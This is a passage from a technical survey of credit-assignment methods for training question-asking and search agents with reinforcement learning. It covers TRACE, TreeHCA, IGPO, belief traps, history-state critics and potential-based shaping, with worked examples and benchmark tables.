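A call that halves d gets a credit of log 2, or about 0.69, whether d falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2. A call that adds nothing gets zero credit, and one that makes the right answer less likely gets negative credit. The credits in a rollout add up to log(d₀ / d_T), where T is the number of calls, so the agent can't raise the total by repeating a search that brings nothing new.

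A search often returns only a list of links, and the answer becomes more predictable only when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with the credits of the next two, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. If a search has a credit of 0, opening a page has 0.69 and the next call has 0, the search gets an averaged credit of 0.8 × 0.69 / 2.44, or about 0.23. Calls near the end of the rollout also receive a share of the outcome advantage. The trainer then multiplies each turn's credit by 0.2 and adds the result to GRPO's advantage for the whole rollout.

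When all eight rollouts fail, the GRPO part is zero but the turn credits remain, so a search that found the right document can still become more likely even though the agent then answered wrongly.

Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on synthetic questions whose answers require evidence from several documents. During training, the models searched a fixed collection of documents and could make up to 60 tool calls per rollout. Of the four test benchmarks, BrowseComp-Plus also uses a fixed collection, and the other three use the open web.

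| Model | Training | BrowseComp-Plus | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSPO | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GiGPO | 33.0 | 29.7 |
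| Qwen3-30B-A3B | TRACE | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Outcome rewards alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained models. TRACE added about five points to the average over GRPO, and the smaller agent started making longer searches earlier in training.

The researchers also varied parts of the method on the smaller model, with one training run per setting. Without the turn credits, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 30.0, the same as with GRPO. The longest look-ahead they tried also reduced accuracy, to 28.9, probably because calls got credit for later discoveries they contributed little to. Giving the turn credits too much weight reduced accuracy to 31.1. Accuracy was 32.4 when they used plain changes in log-probability instead of the ratio, which scored 35.5 in the same test.

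TRACE can do more than reduce noise because its credit does not depend on how the current policy uses a reply. If training has made the agent ignore evidence, that evidence can still change the frozen copy's predictions. The credit also responds to progress that is too small to show up in outcomes. Suppose a page raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.1% to 1%. The success rate of an agent that answers with these probabilities rises by less than one percentage point, but TRACE credits the page with about 0.40, more than half the credit for halving d.

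The frozen copy interprets evidence only as well as the untrained model. If that model cannot interpret a laboratory result, ordering the test gets no credit, and if it takes the result as evidence against the correct answer, ordering the test gets negative credit. TRACE therefore breaks the coupling only where the initial model can interpret evidence at least a little.

Replacing the frozen initial model with a checkpoint from step 200 of training raised accuracy only from 35.6 to 36.1, so weak reading by the frozen model was probably not the main obstacle on these tasks. TRACE's gain may come mostly from lower noise and from learning in groups where every attempt fails. A harder test would start from a model that asks sensible questions but is known to misuse the replies.

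Looking ahead also helps with clues that are useless on their own. In the example of the two file formats, an ideal reader gives the right answer a probability of 50% at the start, 50% after the first lookup and 100% after the second. The one-step credits are 0 and 2.07. If these are the only two calls, averaging gives the first lookup a credit of 0.92, before any share of the outcome score is added. An agent that stops after one lookup still gets no turn credit for it.

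Tao and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with short, known answers. A program can be correct in many forms, so the probability of one reference version would be a poor measure of progress. The turn credits also reward gathering evidence rather than success, so they carry the same risks as information-gain rewards.

### Hindsight ratios

The methods so far look forward from an action to its results. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the result and calculate how likely it is that the agent had taken a particular action. For a reward of 0 or 1, the hindsight ratio is

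ρ = Pr(action | history, success) / Pr(action | history)

By Bayes' rule, this equals Q / V, the action value divided by the value of the history. In the cough example with only the medicine question, the agent asks in half of all rollouts but in 58.3% of the successful ones. The ratio is 1.17, which matches Q / V = 0.84 / 0.72. If the agent ignored the replies, successful rollouts would contain the question no more often than others and the ratio would be 1, so an exact hindsight ratio gives no credit for information the agent doesn't use.

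The probability in the numerator is the hard part to estimate. The original method trains a separate network to estimate it. As Pignatelli and colleagues explain, comparing that network's output with the policy shows which past actions deserve credit for an outcome. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan et al., 2026) uses the language model itself instead. Its method, HCAPO, gives the model a successful outcome and has it score the actions that the agent took. HCAPO then divides each score by the rollout's average score and uses the result to adjust the action's credit.

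HCAPO could in principle credit a good question whose reply the agent ignored, if the model rates the question as useful in hindsight. That depends on how well the model reasons, and Tan and colleagues warn that small models may give imprecise scores. The scoring prompts also reveal the outcome, so they differ from anything the policy is given in normal use.

### TreeHCA: revisiting the turn that went wrong

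Hindsight cannot compare alternatives that the agent never tried. Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TREEHCA*, use it to decide where to collect more rollouts as well as how to assign credit. Their main version works as follows:

1. The agent completes ten rollouts of a problem.
2. The current policy scores each turn by how much it changed the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens.
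3. The trainer selects up to six of the lowest-scoring turns, giving priority to those below −0.14, and returns to the history before each one.
4. From each of these histories, the agent tries two new decisions, including any tool calls. The trainer chooses one at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and the agent continues from there to a final answer. The original continuation stays in the data.
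5. The trainer repeats steps 2 to 4 once.

The result is a tree of rollouts with shared beginnings. In one training example, the question is which team Juwan Howard beat to win his first NBA Finals. The agent has found that he won with Miami in 2012, but not who the opponent was. One branch answers "San Antonio Spurs" and fails, while the other searches once more, finds the Oklahoma City Thunder and succeeds. Because the two branches have the same history, comparing their outcomes isolates the decision to keep searching.

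Choosing promising alternatives makes the tree more successful than the policy is. TreeHCA corrects for this with inverse weights. If the exponentials of two candidates' scores are 1 and 3, the trainer chooses the second three times as often, so each result from it should count a third as much. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that weights based on this principle recover the policy's true average when the trainer draws candidates from a pool this way.

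TreeHCA first gives every final answer its GRPO advantage as credit. It then works backwards, giving each earlier turn a weighted average of the credits of the turns that follow it, with smaller weights for higher-scoring turns. For example, if an original turn with a weight of 2 fails (advantage −1) and its replacement with a weight of 2/3 succeeds (advantage +1), the turn before them gets a credit of −0.5.

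This calculation goes beyond the proof. The original turn is a branching point because its score was low, but the low score also gives it a larger weight, so the failure can count too heavily against the turn before it. The scores are also only a proxy for the exact hindsight ratio, so experiments have to show whether the weights help.

On four benchmarks that require combining facts from several passages, TreeHCA answered 48.5% of questions correctly with Qwen3-4B, compared with 46.0% for GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 50.3% and 48.0%. On three benchmarks of simpler questions, TreeHCA beat GRPO by 1.4 points with the 4B model and 2.5 points with the 8B model. The GRPO figures come from an earlier paper.

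TreeHCA led the best competing methods on the multi-passage benchmarks by only 0.9 and 1.6 points. Its results had standard deviations of 0.75 and 1.27 points over three training runs, so this lead is uncertain. Training took about 10% longer than with AT²PO, a tree method that branches where the policy is uncertain.

A test on one benchmark with Qwen3-4B separates the two parts of the method, although with only one training run per row.

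| Where the trainer branches | How it assigns credit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low hindsight scores | TreeHCA | 51.8% |
| Uncertain decisions | TreeHCA | 51.2% |
| Uncertain decisions | AT²PO | 50.8% |
| Low hindsight scores | AT²PO | 49.6% |
| Random turns | TreeHCA | 49.0% |
| No branching | GSPO | 47.5% |

Random branching did better than none, and branching at low-scoring turns did better still when TreeHCA also assigned the credit. With AT²PO's credit assignment, branching at uncertain decisions worked better. This fits the argument that the credit rule has to correct for how the trainer chose the rollouts.

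TreeHCA's final credit comes from the success of rollouts that the current policy completes, so it mainly reduces noise. An agent that ignores replies would fail about as often in branches that contain good questions as in the others. The extra branches can still help if they add informative replies, because these give belief tracking more to learn from, even if asking questions does not yet raise the success rate.

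TreeHCA can choose a useful question from a small set of candidates, but only if the policy proposes one. If an agent asks a question 1% of the time, the two new decisions at a branching point include a question only about 2% of the time.

### Bounded adjustments and smaller critics

*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) compares the policy with a copy of itself that is also given a short description of a relevant skill. If the description makes the agent's action more probable, the method counts the action as evidence that the rollout will succeed. It starts with the group's success rate as its estimate of the chance of success, adds the evidence from each turn, and gives more weight to turns that move the estimate toward the actual outcome. On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 89.1% of the time with this method, compared with 81.2% with GRPO.

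Li's adjustment changes the size of the outcome advantage but never its sign. The advice may help the model recognize a good question, but if the rollout fails, training still makes that question less likely, though perhaps less so than the agent's other actions. When every rollout in a group fails, the advantage is zero, so the adjustment has no effect.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to a trained critic, which predicts one value before each complete response and another before each token. The turn-level prediction sets the average credit for a response, and the token-level predictions distribute credit within it. The critic keeps only the first two of the pretrained model's 28 layers. In the paper's tests, this cut the critic's computing time by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop while raising success. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld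 and 76.0% on WebShop.

A critic can reduce noise because it learns from many rollouts, including rollouts on other problems. But VETTA trains its critic to predict the current policy's rewards. If the agent asks a question and doesn't use the reply, an accurate critic will not predict a higher reward after the question.

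## Advantage estimates that misprice information

An agent can use replies well and still get the wrong credit for its questions, because PPO calculates advantages partly from a critic's predictions. If the critic overestimates or underestimates how much a reply improves the agent's expected return, the question that prompted the reply gets too much or too little credit.

### Temporal-difference errors and λ

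A temporal-difference error, or TD error, compares two successive predictions of the critic:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward on turn t and γ is the discount factor. V is zero after the last turn. If the critic is exact, the average of δₜ over the possible replies is the advantage of the action. The formula uses the prediction V(hₜ₊₁) in place of the rewards that actually follow, which is called bootstrapping.

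Generalized advantage estimation, which John Schulman and others introduced in 2015, adds up the TD errors from turn t onwards with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The trainer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the first TD error counts. If λ and γ are both 1, every prediction after V(hₜ) is added once and subtracted once, leaving the total reward that followed minus V(hₜ).

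Suppose the agent with the coughing patient asks about the change of medicine and hears "yes", then asks about sleep, and then diagnoses a side effect. An accurate critic predicts 0.72 at the start, 0.75 after the "yes" and still 0.75 after the reply about sleep. The TD errors are 0.03, 0, and then either 0.25 for a right diagnosis or −0.75 for a wrong one. The medicine question gets this credit:

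| λ | If the diagnosis is right | If the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 0.5 | +0.09 | −0.16 |
| 1 | +0.28 | −0.72 |

Over all patients, the average estimate of the question's advantage equals the true value of 0.12 at each setting of λ. The standard deviation of the estimates is 0.37 at λ = 1 and 0.09 at λ = 0, where luck in the final diagnosis has no effect.

The low noise at λ = 0 depends on a good critic. If the critic always predicts 0.72, the first two TD errors are zero and the question's average credit is 0.12 λ². The question gets the full 0.12 at λ = 1, but only 0.03 at λ = 0.5 and zero at λ = 0. With language models, a step is often one token instead of one turn, so with such a critic and λ = 0.95, a token would receive less than 1% of the credit for a reward 100 tokens later.

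### A critic that knows only the hidden state

In a simulator, the trainer can give the critic the hidden state, since the agent does not need the critic after training. This is called asymmetric actor-critic. Pinto and colleagues used it in 2017 to train robots, with a critic that received only the state. Baisero and Amato analyzed what happens when the policy depends on the agent's history but the critic does not.

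In a medical consultation, for example, the illness never changes. A critic whose only input is the illness therefore predicts the same value before and after every question, so every question has a TD error of zero. At λ = 0, the medicine question and the sleep question get identical credit, although only the medicine question raises accuracy, from 60% to 84%. The agent may still learn that diagnosing at once does worse than average, but it cannot learn which question to ask.

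Baisero and Amato tested such critics on versions of Heaven/Hell, the problem in which Aberdeen and Baxter's controllers had to remember a signpost. In these versions, a priest replaces the signpost. The agent earns 1 for reaching heaven and −1 for reaching hell, and the state consists of its position and heaven's location. Suppose that at the fork the agent turns toward heaven if it has visited the priest and guesses otherwise. Its expected reward there is 1 if it has visited the priest and 0 if it hasn't.

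A state-only critic has to predict the same value in both cases, perhaps 0.5 if the cases are equally common. A trip from the fork to the priest and back starts and ends at 0.5, so without discounting its TD errors add up to zero. The critic may predict a higher value at the priest's position, where every agent has just learned the answer, but any extra credit this gives the walk to the priest is cancelled by negative credit for the walk back.

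Baisero and Amato prove two general results about state-only critics:

- **Theorem 4.1.** A value that depends only on the state, and not on time, is generally ill-defined. It would have to average over all the histories that can lead to the state, but histories of different lengths have no common probability distribution. In practice the critic's target keeps shifting with the histories in recent batches.
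- **Theorem 4.2.** Even a well-defined state value is generally biased. Its average over the agent's belief need not equal V(h), the value of the history.

The proof of Theorem 4.2 uses two histories that lead to the same belief but to different behaviour. In one of the test mazes, an agent learns the same thing by turning left four times as by turning right four times, but a neural network may act differently after each. The average state value is the same for both histories, so it cannot match both of their true values. A state-only critic avoids this problem if each observation reveals the whole state and the policy uses only the latest observation. The camera images in Pinto and colleagues' robot tasks came close to revealing the whole state.

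Bootstrapping introduces the bias. At λ = γ = 1, the state-only critic is only a baseline, and the credit for an action is the final reward minus V(s). This baseline averages out of the gradient because the agent chooses without knowing the state. An agent that asks one question and then diagnoses would earn an average reward of 0.84 with the medicine question and 0.60 with the sleep question. Subtracting the same average baseline from both leaves the difference of 0.24 unchanged. A trainer with a state-only critic can therefore remove the bias by setting λ to 1, but this adds noise.

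### Adding the history

Baisero and Amato's remedy keeps the state but adds the history. Their Theorem 5.1 says that the history-state value V(h, s) is an unbiased estimate of V(h):

V(h) = E[ V(h, s) | h ]

where the average runs over the agent's belief about s. For the agent that asks the medicine question half the time, the history-state value at the start is 0.45 if the patient has the side effect and 0.90 if the patient has an infection. With belief at 40% and 60%, the average is 0.72, as it should be. After a "yes", the values are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.75. The TD errors for the question then average the correct 0.12.

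When the critic is given the state, individual TD errors vary more than with an exact history critic. Their standard deviation is 0.45 instead of 0.09, and they range from −0.90 for a patient with an infection who says yes to +0.55 for a patient with the side effect who says yes. The exact gradient does not need the state, and Baisero and Amato argue that this is true in general. They conjecture that the state helps because a critic has to learn to summarize a long history, and the state hints at what that summary should contain.

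They compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each setting and advantages based on a single TD error.

| Tasks | History critic | State-only critic | History-state critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell-3 and -4 | Failed | Failed | Solved |
| Shopping-5 and -6 | Worse or slower | Slow, suboptimal | Best |
| Car-Flag | Failed | Did well | Did well |
| Cleaner | Did well | Unstable, then collapsed | Did well |
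| Memory-Four-Rooms, two sizes | Did well | Failed | Did well |

The history critic failed on Heaven-Hell even though its target is correct, so removing the bias was not enough. The critic also had to learn accurate values. The critics' predictions at the fork in Heaven-Hell-4 are consistent with this explanation. The state-only critic predicted the same value whether or not the agent had visited the priest, while the history-state critic learned to predict a higher value after the visit.

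*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu et al., 2025) confirms that state-only critics are also biased in tasks of fixed length. It also shows that, under standard assumptions from complexity theory, the ordinary algorithm with the remedy, a history-state critic, can need a number of rollouts that grows faster than any power of the problem's size, even when observations are reasonably informative about the state. Each update does only about as much computation as there are sampled steps, so a problem that requires a huge amount of computation also requires a huge number of samples.

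### Reusing the policy's memory

A history-state critic usually needs its own network to summarize the history h, separate from the policy's. In October 2026, Louette and colleagues showed that the critic can use the policy's summary instead. Their memory-state critic receives the state s and the policy's memory z, the internal representation from which the policy chooses its actions. They prove that V(s, z) equals V(s, h).

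The critic can estimate value from the state s and the memory z together, because the policy's future actions depend on the past only through z, while the environment's future depends on s and those actions. Memory alone would not be enough, since two histories can produce the same memory in different states. The trainer adjusts the memory using only the policy gradient, not the critic's errors.

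Louette and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone that uses an onboard camera and has ten seconds to catch another drone. Over 20 runs per critic, the memory-state critic learned faster than the history-state critic and at least matched its final return. The memory-state critic did about as well as a state-only critic in an open arena, and only marginally better in an arena with a wall that could hide the target.

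The gap is much smaller than in Heaven-Hell. The drone rarely has to make a detour for information, so the state determines most of its expected return. The trainer also used λ = 0.95, which relies less on the critic than a single TD error does and may have reduced the effect of the critic's errors.

### Belief traps

A critic that reads the agent's whole transcript avoids the state-only bias, but it can still fail to account for what the agent will do next. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, which preceded their work on self-locking, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that start with good questions and then get stuck. In one puzzle, a man watches the execution of someone who looks exactly like him. The agent asks whether the executed man was an identical twin, hears "yes", and then asks almost the same question again.

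They measure the agent's distance from the answer by

Ψ = −log b

where b is the probability that its belief gives to the true hidden state. Ψ is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth, and it grows as b shrinks. A belief trap is a set of beliefs that the agent does not leave during the rollout and in which Ψ does not fall, on average, from one turn to the next.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which an agent enters such a trap once Ψ passes a threshold. The main assumption is that the agent updates its belief less accurately the further that belief is from the truth, with an error that grows at least linearly in Ψ. To check this, they compared more than 150,000 belief updates on the film-preference task with a simple statistical rule that stood in for the ideal update. For both a 7-billion and a 32-billion-parameter model, the lower edge of the measured errors rose with distance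 from the truth.

### When a good early question gets negative credit

Theorem 2 concerns the credit for questions that the agent asked before it entered the trap. Suppose that the agent enters the trap Δ turns after a good question and then spends L more turns in it before its final answer. The critic's prediction rises with b, with a slope of at least κ. In the trap, b falls by at least ρ per turn on average. If γλ is close to 1, the theorem gives the good question a negative expected advantage whenever

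κρ > Δ / L

Each wasted turn lowers the critic's prediction by at least κρ, so a long useless tail can outweigh the gain from the early questions.

For example, let two good questions raise the critic's prediction from 0.3 to 0.45 and then to 0.6. The agent then enters a trap, and the prediction falls by 0.05 on each of the next eight turns, to 0.2. The agent's final answer is right 20% of the time, so the last TD error averages zero. At γ = λ = 1, the first question's expected advantage is

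0.15 + 0.15 − 8 × 0.05 = −0.10

This example does not satisfy the theorem's condition, which would require 0.05 to exceed 2/8. No rollout can satisfy it if the critic's predictions stay between 0 and 1, as the proof assumes, because the prediction would have to fall by more than Δ during the tail, and Δ is at least 1. The condition is too strict because the proof allows every turn before the trap to raise the prediction by as much as 1. The advantage turns negative whenever the fall in the tail exceeds the rise before it.

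A lower λ gives the tail less weight. At γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the same question has an expected advantage of about +0.05, and at λ = 0 it has +0.15.

The theorem also assumes a critic that follows the agent's belief but does not account for the trap. In the example, the critic predicts a 60% chance of success just before the agent gets stuck, when the real chance is 20%. A critic that had learned from enough such rollouts would predict 20% at that point, and its predictions would not systematically fall afterwards.

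The negative credit may be accurate. At λ = γ = 1, an error in the critic's first prediction only shifts the baseline. If the agent would be right 30% of the time by answering at once, but only 20% of the time after asking and getting stuck, asking lowers its expected reward, so the gradient is correct for the current policy, as in the two-step example.

Zou and colleagues looked for the effect in failed rollouts from a fixed policy. The average advantage of the first 500 tokens was higher when they cut rollouts off at the trap than when they allowed longer rollouts. However, they trained with PPO using γ = λ = 1, which gives every early token in a failed rollout an advantage of 0 − V(hₜ), however long the tail is. If the check used the same settings, the difference must have another source, such as a change in which rollouts count as failures or the rescaling of advantages within a batch.

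### Cutting rollouts short

Their remedy, T3, stops a training rollout when the agent appears to have entered a trap. The trainer then updates the policy on the shortened rollout with PPO, GRPO or GSPO as usual. Since nobody can observe the trap directly, the rule for stopping depends on the task:

- In a number-guessing game, the rollout stops as soon as a guess contradicts earlier feedback.
- In circuit decoding, where the agent tests hidden logic circuits to identify them from a list, it stops after three tests in a row that rule out no candidate.
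- In situation puzzles like the one about the execution, it stops after five consecutive replies of "unknown".
- In film-preference estimation and film recommendation, it stops when the agent's estimate moves away from the user's true preferences twice in a row.

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's test scores, multiplied by 100. The score for situation puzzles measures word overlap with the true explanation, and the other scores measure the share of successful answers.

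| Task | Untrained | PPO | PPO with T3 | GRPO | GRPO with T3 | GSPO | GSPO with T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit decoding | 12.50 | 61.67 | 77.83 | 79.33 | 81.33 | 77.67 | 81.00 |
| Situation puzzles | 19.46 | 28.77 | 36.85 | 36.46 | 39.45 | 36.63 | 36.96 |
| Number guessing | 20.94 | 91.62 | 93.98 | 61.26 | 91.36 | 96.07 | 99.74 |
| Preference estimation | 23.67 | 42.00 | 49.00 | 51.67 | 52.33 | 59.00 | 62.00 |
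| Film recommendation | 27.67 | 24.33 | 38.00 | 12.00 | 32.67 | 14.67 | 55.67 |

Zou and colleagues summarize the gains as up to 30 points, although GSPO gained 41 points on film recommendation. With all three algorithms, ordinary training on that task left the model worse than it started, so part of T3's gain there comes from preventing this decline. Shorter rollouts also reduce computation. With PPO on circuit decoding, T3 needed 34% fewer tokens to reach a reward of 0.65.

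The benefit depended on the model. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained little from T3, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions showed clear gains. Llama-3.1-8B also gained little, but a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gained a lot. Zou and colleagues favour the explanation that a model with very weak belief tracking gets stuck so early that little useful behaviour remains after the cut.

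### Why truncation might help

The three largest gains in the table, of 41.0, 30.1 and 20.7 points, came with GSPO and GRPO. Neither algorithm has a critic, so the mechanism in Theorem 2 cannot explain these gains.

Truncation may instead work by changing the reward. If a truncated rollout scores zero because it contains no final answer, a guess in the number game that contradicts earlier feedback immediately loses the game. The agent then has an incentive to keep its guesses consistent with the evidence, even in rollouts where it would have recovered by luck. This would train belief tracking more directly than the final score does. An experiment that penalized the same mistakes but let the rollout continue could separate this effect from the effect of removing the later steps.

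Some of T3's benefit does not require detecting traps. On circuit decoding with PPO, stopping at random with a 10% probability per turn raised the score from 61.67 to 69.00, nearly half of T3's gain. Stopping with a 50% probability lowered the score to 13.17, about the level of the untrained model.

Results also depend on how many unproductive turns pass before stopping. In circuit decoding, stopping after two gave a score of 69.17, compared with 77.83 after three and 79.33 after four. Preference estimation did better with a quicker stop, scoring 49.00 after two unproductive turns and 44.33 after four, with no gain over ordinary PPO after seven.

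The rule for preference estimation uses the user's true preferences, which a trainer may not have. Zou and colleagues also tried stopping when the agent's estimate was barely changing. With PPO, this alternative scored between 44.33 and 50.67, depending on the threshold, compared with 49.00 for the original rule. A version that adjusted the threshold during training reached 60.33 at one setting, but the other four settings scored between 39.67 and 44.33, close to ordinary PPO's 42.00.

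### The cost of stopping too early

If a rule stops a rollout that is going well, the good questions in it get less credit. To measure this, Zou and colleagues cut a random share of successful rollouts at the third turn. The average advantage of the early tokens fell as that share increased.

They also derive a limit on how often such false stops happen. The rule watches a noisy measure of progress and stops after k turns below a threshold. Let a be the gap between the least progress that a healthy agent makes per turn and the threshold, after allowing for any systematic error in the measure. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent between turns, then

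probability of a false stop over k turns ≤ exp(−k a² / (2σ²))

With a equal to σ, the limit is 37% for two turns and 8% for five.

This guarantee assumes that a healthy agent makes some progress on every turn, which is false when clues are useful only together. In the example of the two file formats, even a perfect reasoner makes no progress on the first lookup. A rule that stopped after one unproductive turn would end the rollout before the second lookup, which would have revealed the answer. Any fixed waiting period has the same problem if the agent needs more turns than that to gather the clues that change its belief.

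### A floor based on the value of information

The history-based critics above give little credit to information that the current policy fails to use. In October 2026, Strauss and colleagues proposed using the ideal value of information to set a critic's training targets in Q-learning. Q-learning trains a critic to predict the reward from taking an action and then acting optimally. The target is ordinarily the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If a look leads to reward hundreds of steps later, its value has to spread backwards through hundreds of these targets.

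Strauss and colleagues would set a minimum, or floor, for the target of the action that obtains the observation:

floor = L + γⁿ b

Here n is the number of steps from that action to a later decision. L is the expected return if the agent follows its exploring policy until that decision, makes the decision without using anything it has learned since choosing to look, and acts optimally afterwards. The second term adds b, which is how much the observation could improve the later decision. The critic trains on the larger of the usual target and the floor.

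In the cough example without discounting, L is 0.60 and b is 0.24, so the floor for asking the medicine question is 0.84. The floor would be the same even if the agent made its diagnosis a hundred steps later. To estimate b, the trainer would hide the observation in recorded histories and compare the value of the best decision with and without it. The critic would have to estimate correctly which diagnosis is better after each reply, but the policy would not yet have to act on those estimates. The floor could therefore weaken the coupling if the recorded rollouts contain enough examples of both diagnoses after both replies.

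If all the quantities are exact, the floor never exceeds the action's optimal value, so it cannot reward an observation for more than it could be worth. The definition of b also handles observations that overlap or complement each other, by maximizing an observation's value over different sets of later observations to leave out. When a later observation would only repeat an earlier one, leaving out the repeat lets the earlier one keep its credit.

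When two clues are useful only together, keeping the later one in the calculation lets the first receive credit. Suppose that after looking up one file format, an exploring agent looks up the other in a fifth of its rollouts. The first lookup then gets a b of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, even though it reveals nothing useful alone.

Estimation errors could undo these guarantees. Because the critic trains on the larger of the usual target and the estimated floor, errors in the floor raise its target more than they lower it. Suppose a question is useless, and the usual target and the true floor are both 0.60. If the estimated floor is 0.70 half the time and 0.50 the other half, the critic's target averages 0.65, and the question appears to be worth 0.05. Strauss and colleagues expect their floor to be less noisy than a simpler one that credits an action with everything the agent learns afterwards, but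 they have neither proved this nor implemented the floor. Their pilot experiment tested only a method for retrieving stored memories, which they trained with ordinary PPO.

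## Rewarding information gain at each turn

Strauss and colleagues' floor requires an estimate of how much each observation could improve a later decision. A simpler method is to reward each turn by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. TRACE and DREAM both use versions of this method, DREAM through its decoder's prediction of z. This takes little compute with a language model, which can calculate the probability of any text.

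### How IGPO pays for a search

Several recent methods build on IGPO, which Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*. It works as follows:

1. The agent completes 16 rollouts of each question. In every turn but the last, it reasons, runs a web search and receives the results.
2. After each turn t, the trainer appends the correct answer to the transcript and calculates the average log-probability of its tokens under the current policy. Call this ℓₜ.
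3. The reward for the turn is the information gain gₜ = ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁. The final turn instead earns a score for the overlap between the words of the agent's answer and those of the correct one.
4. The trainer standardizes the gains within each group of rollouts by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It standardizes the final scores separately.
5. Each turn's credit is its own standardized reward plus those of all later turns. This replaces GRPO's single advantage for the whole rollout.

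The calculation lengthens each training step by less than 0.02%. Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models this way and scored them on seven question-answering benchmarks by word overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The improvement was largest on questions that require several facts. On 2Wiki, a benchmark of such questions, the 7B model scored 57.7 with GRPO and 72.1 with IGPO. The 3B model gained more on average than the 7B model, probably because more of its groups contained only identical scores, which give GRPO no training signal.

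Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that higher gains reduce errors. They assume a link between the gains and the information lost during reasoning, and they prove only that a lower bound on the error rate falls, so the error rate itself may not fall.

### What the gains add up to

Without discounting, which is how Wang and colleagues ran IGPO, the gains from turn t onwards largely cancel:

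gₜ + gₜ₊₁ + … + g_{T−1} = ℓ_{T−1} − ℓₜ₋₁

where T is the final turn. The term ℓₜ₋₁ is already fixed when turn t begins, so it acts as a baseline. The other term, ℓ_{T−1}, is the same for every turn in the rollout. Apart from the effects of standardization, IGPO therefore adds a second outcome score, which is the log-probability of the correct answer just before the agent answers.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent has to find the birthday of a noblewoman's mother. Its three searches have gains of −0.39, 0.45 and 0.78. Wang and colleagues describe the first search as penalized, but its total before standardization is 0.84, slightly more than the third search's 0.78, because that total includes the gains from the two later searches.

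Like TRACE's turn credits, this second score can reinforce useful searches even in a group where every rollout ends in a wrong answer.

### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied rewards of this kind in 1999. They asked which extra rewards a trainer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer, which *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) restates for language models, is potential-based shaping. The trainer chooses a function Φ of the history, called the potential, and adds to each turn the reward

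Fₜ = γ Φ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ)

If n turns remain, including turn t, the discounted sum of these rewards is

γⁿ Φ(h_end) − Φ(hₜ)

If the potential is zero at the end of every rollout, only −Φ(hₜ) is left, and it does not depend on the action at turn t. The action value Q and the value V both fall by Φ(hₜ), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same. The shaping then acts only as a baseline, which can reduce the variance of the gradient estimate but does not change the expected policy gradient, so a true gradient of zero stays zero.

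Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use this result in *TIPS*. Their potential is α times the log-probability that a frozen copy of the policy, the teacher, gives to any acceptable answer. They set the final potential to zero to preserve the best policy. Suppose a search raises the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.8. The search receives a reward of α log 8, or 2.08α. The answering turn then receives −α log 0.8, or 0.22α, as the potential rises to zero, for a total of 2.30α. An agent that answers without searching receives the same 2.30α, all of it on the answering turn, so the extra reward does not give searching an advantage over answering directly.

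Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using PPO with λ and γ both set to 1. The share of exactly correct answers across seven benchmarks was 41.7% with the extra reward and 37.3% without it. An exact critic would learn the offset −Φ(hₜ) and subtract it. If the final potential is zero, the improvement must therefore come from correcting the critic's errors and reducing noise. The training curves fit this explanation, since ordinary PPO lost accuracy late in training and TIPS did not.

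The effect of the extra reward's size is harder to explain. Xie and colleagues varied α to control the average extra reward per turn. Compared with ordinary PPO, Qwen3-4B did 7.3% better when the average was 0.05 to 0.3, but 3.4% worse when it was 0.3 to 1.0. They suggest that a large extra reward competes with the outcome reward. An extra reward that acts only as a baseline can't do that in expectation, although a bad baseline can add enough noise to harm training. If the trainer in practice rewarded only the searches and left out the balancing reward for the answer, the total extra reward would depend on the final belief, and TIPS would change the objective as IGPO does.

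### Changing the objective

A method can escape a true zero gradient only by changing the objective or by following something other than the objective's gradient. IGPO changes the objective because it does not subtract the reward for the final belief.

The two-step example shows how this can help. When asking costs 0.1 and the agent follows the reply 55% of the time, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the probability of asking is −0.05. Now add 0.1 times the log-probability of the correct answer just before the agent answers. If a frozen model that fully trusts the reply measures this probability, asking raises it from 0.5 to 1, for a gain of log 2, or 0.69. The derivative becomes

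0.55 − 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.69 = +0.02

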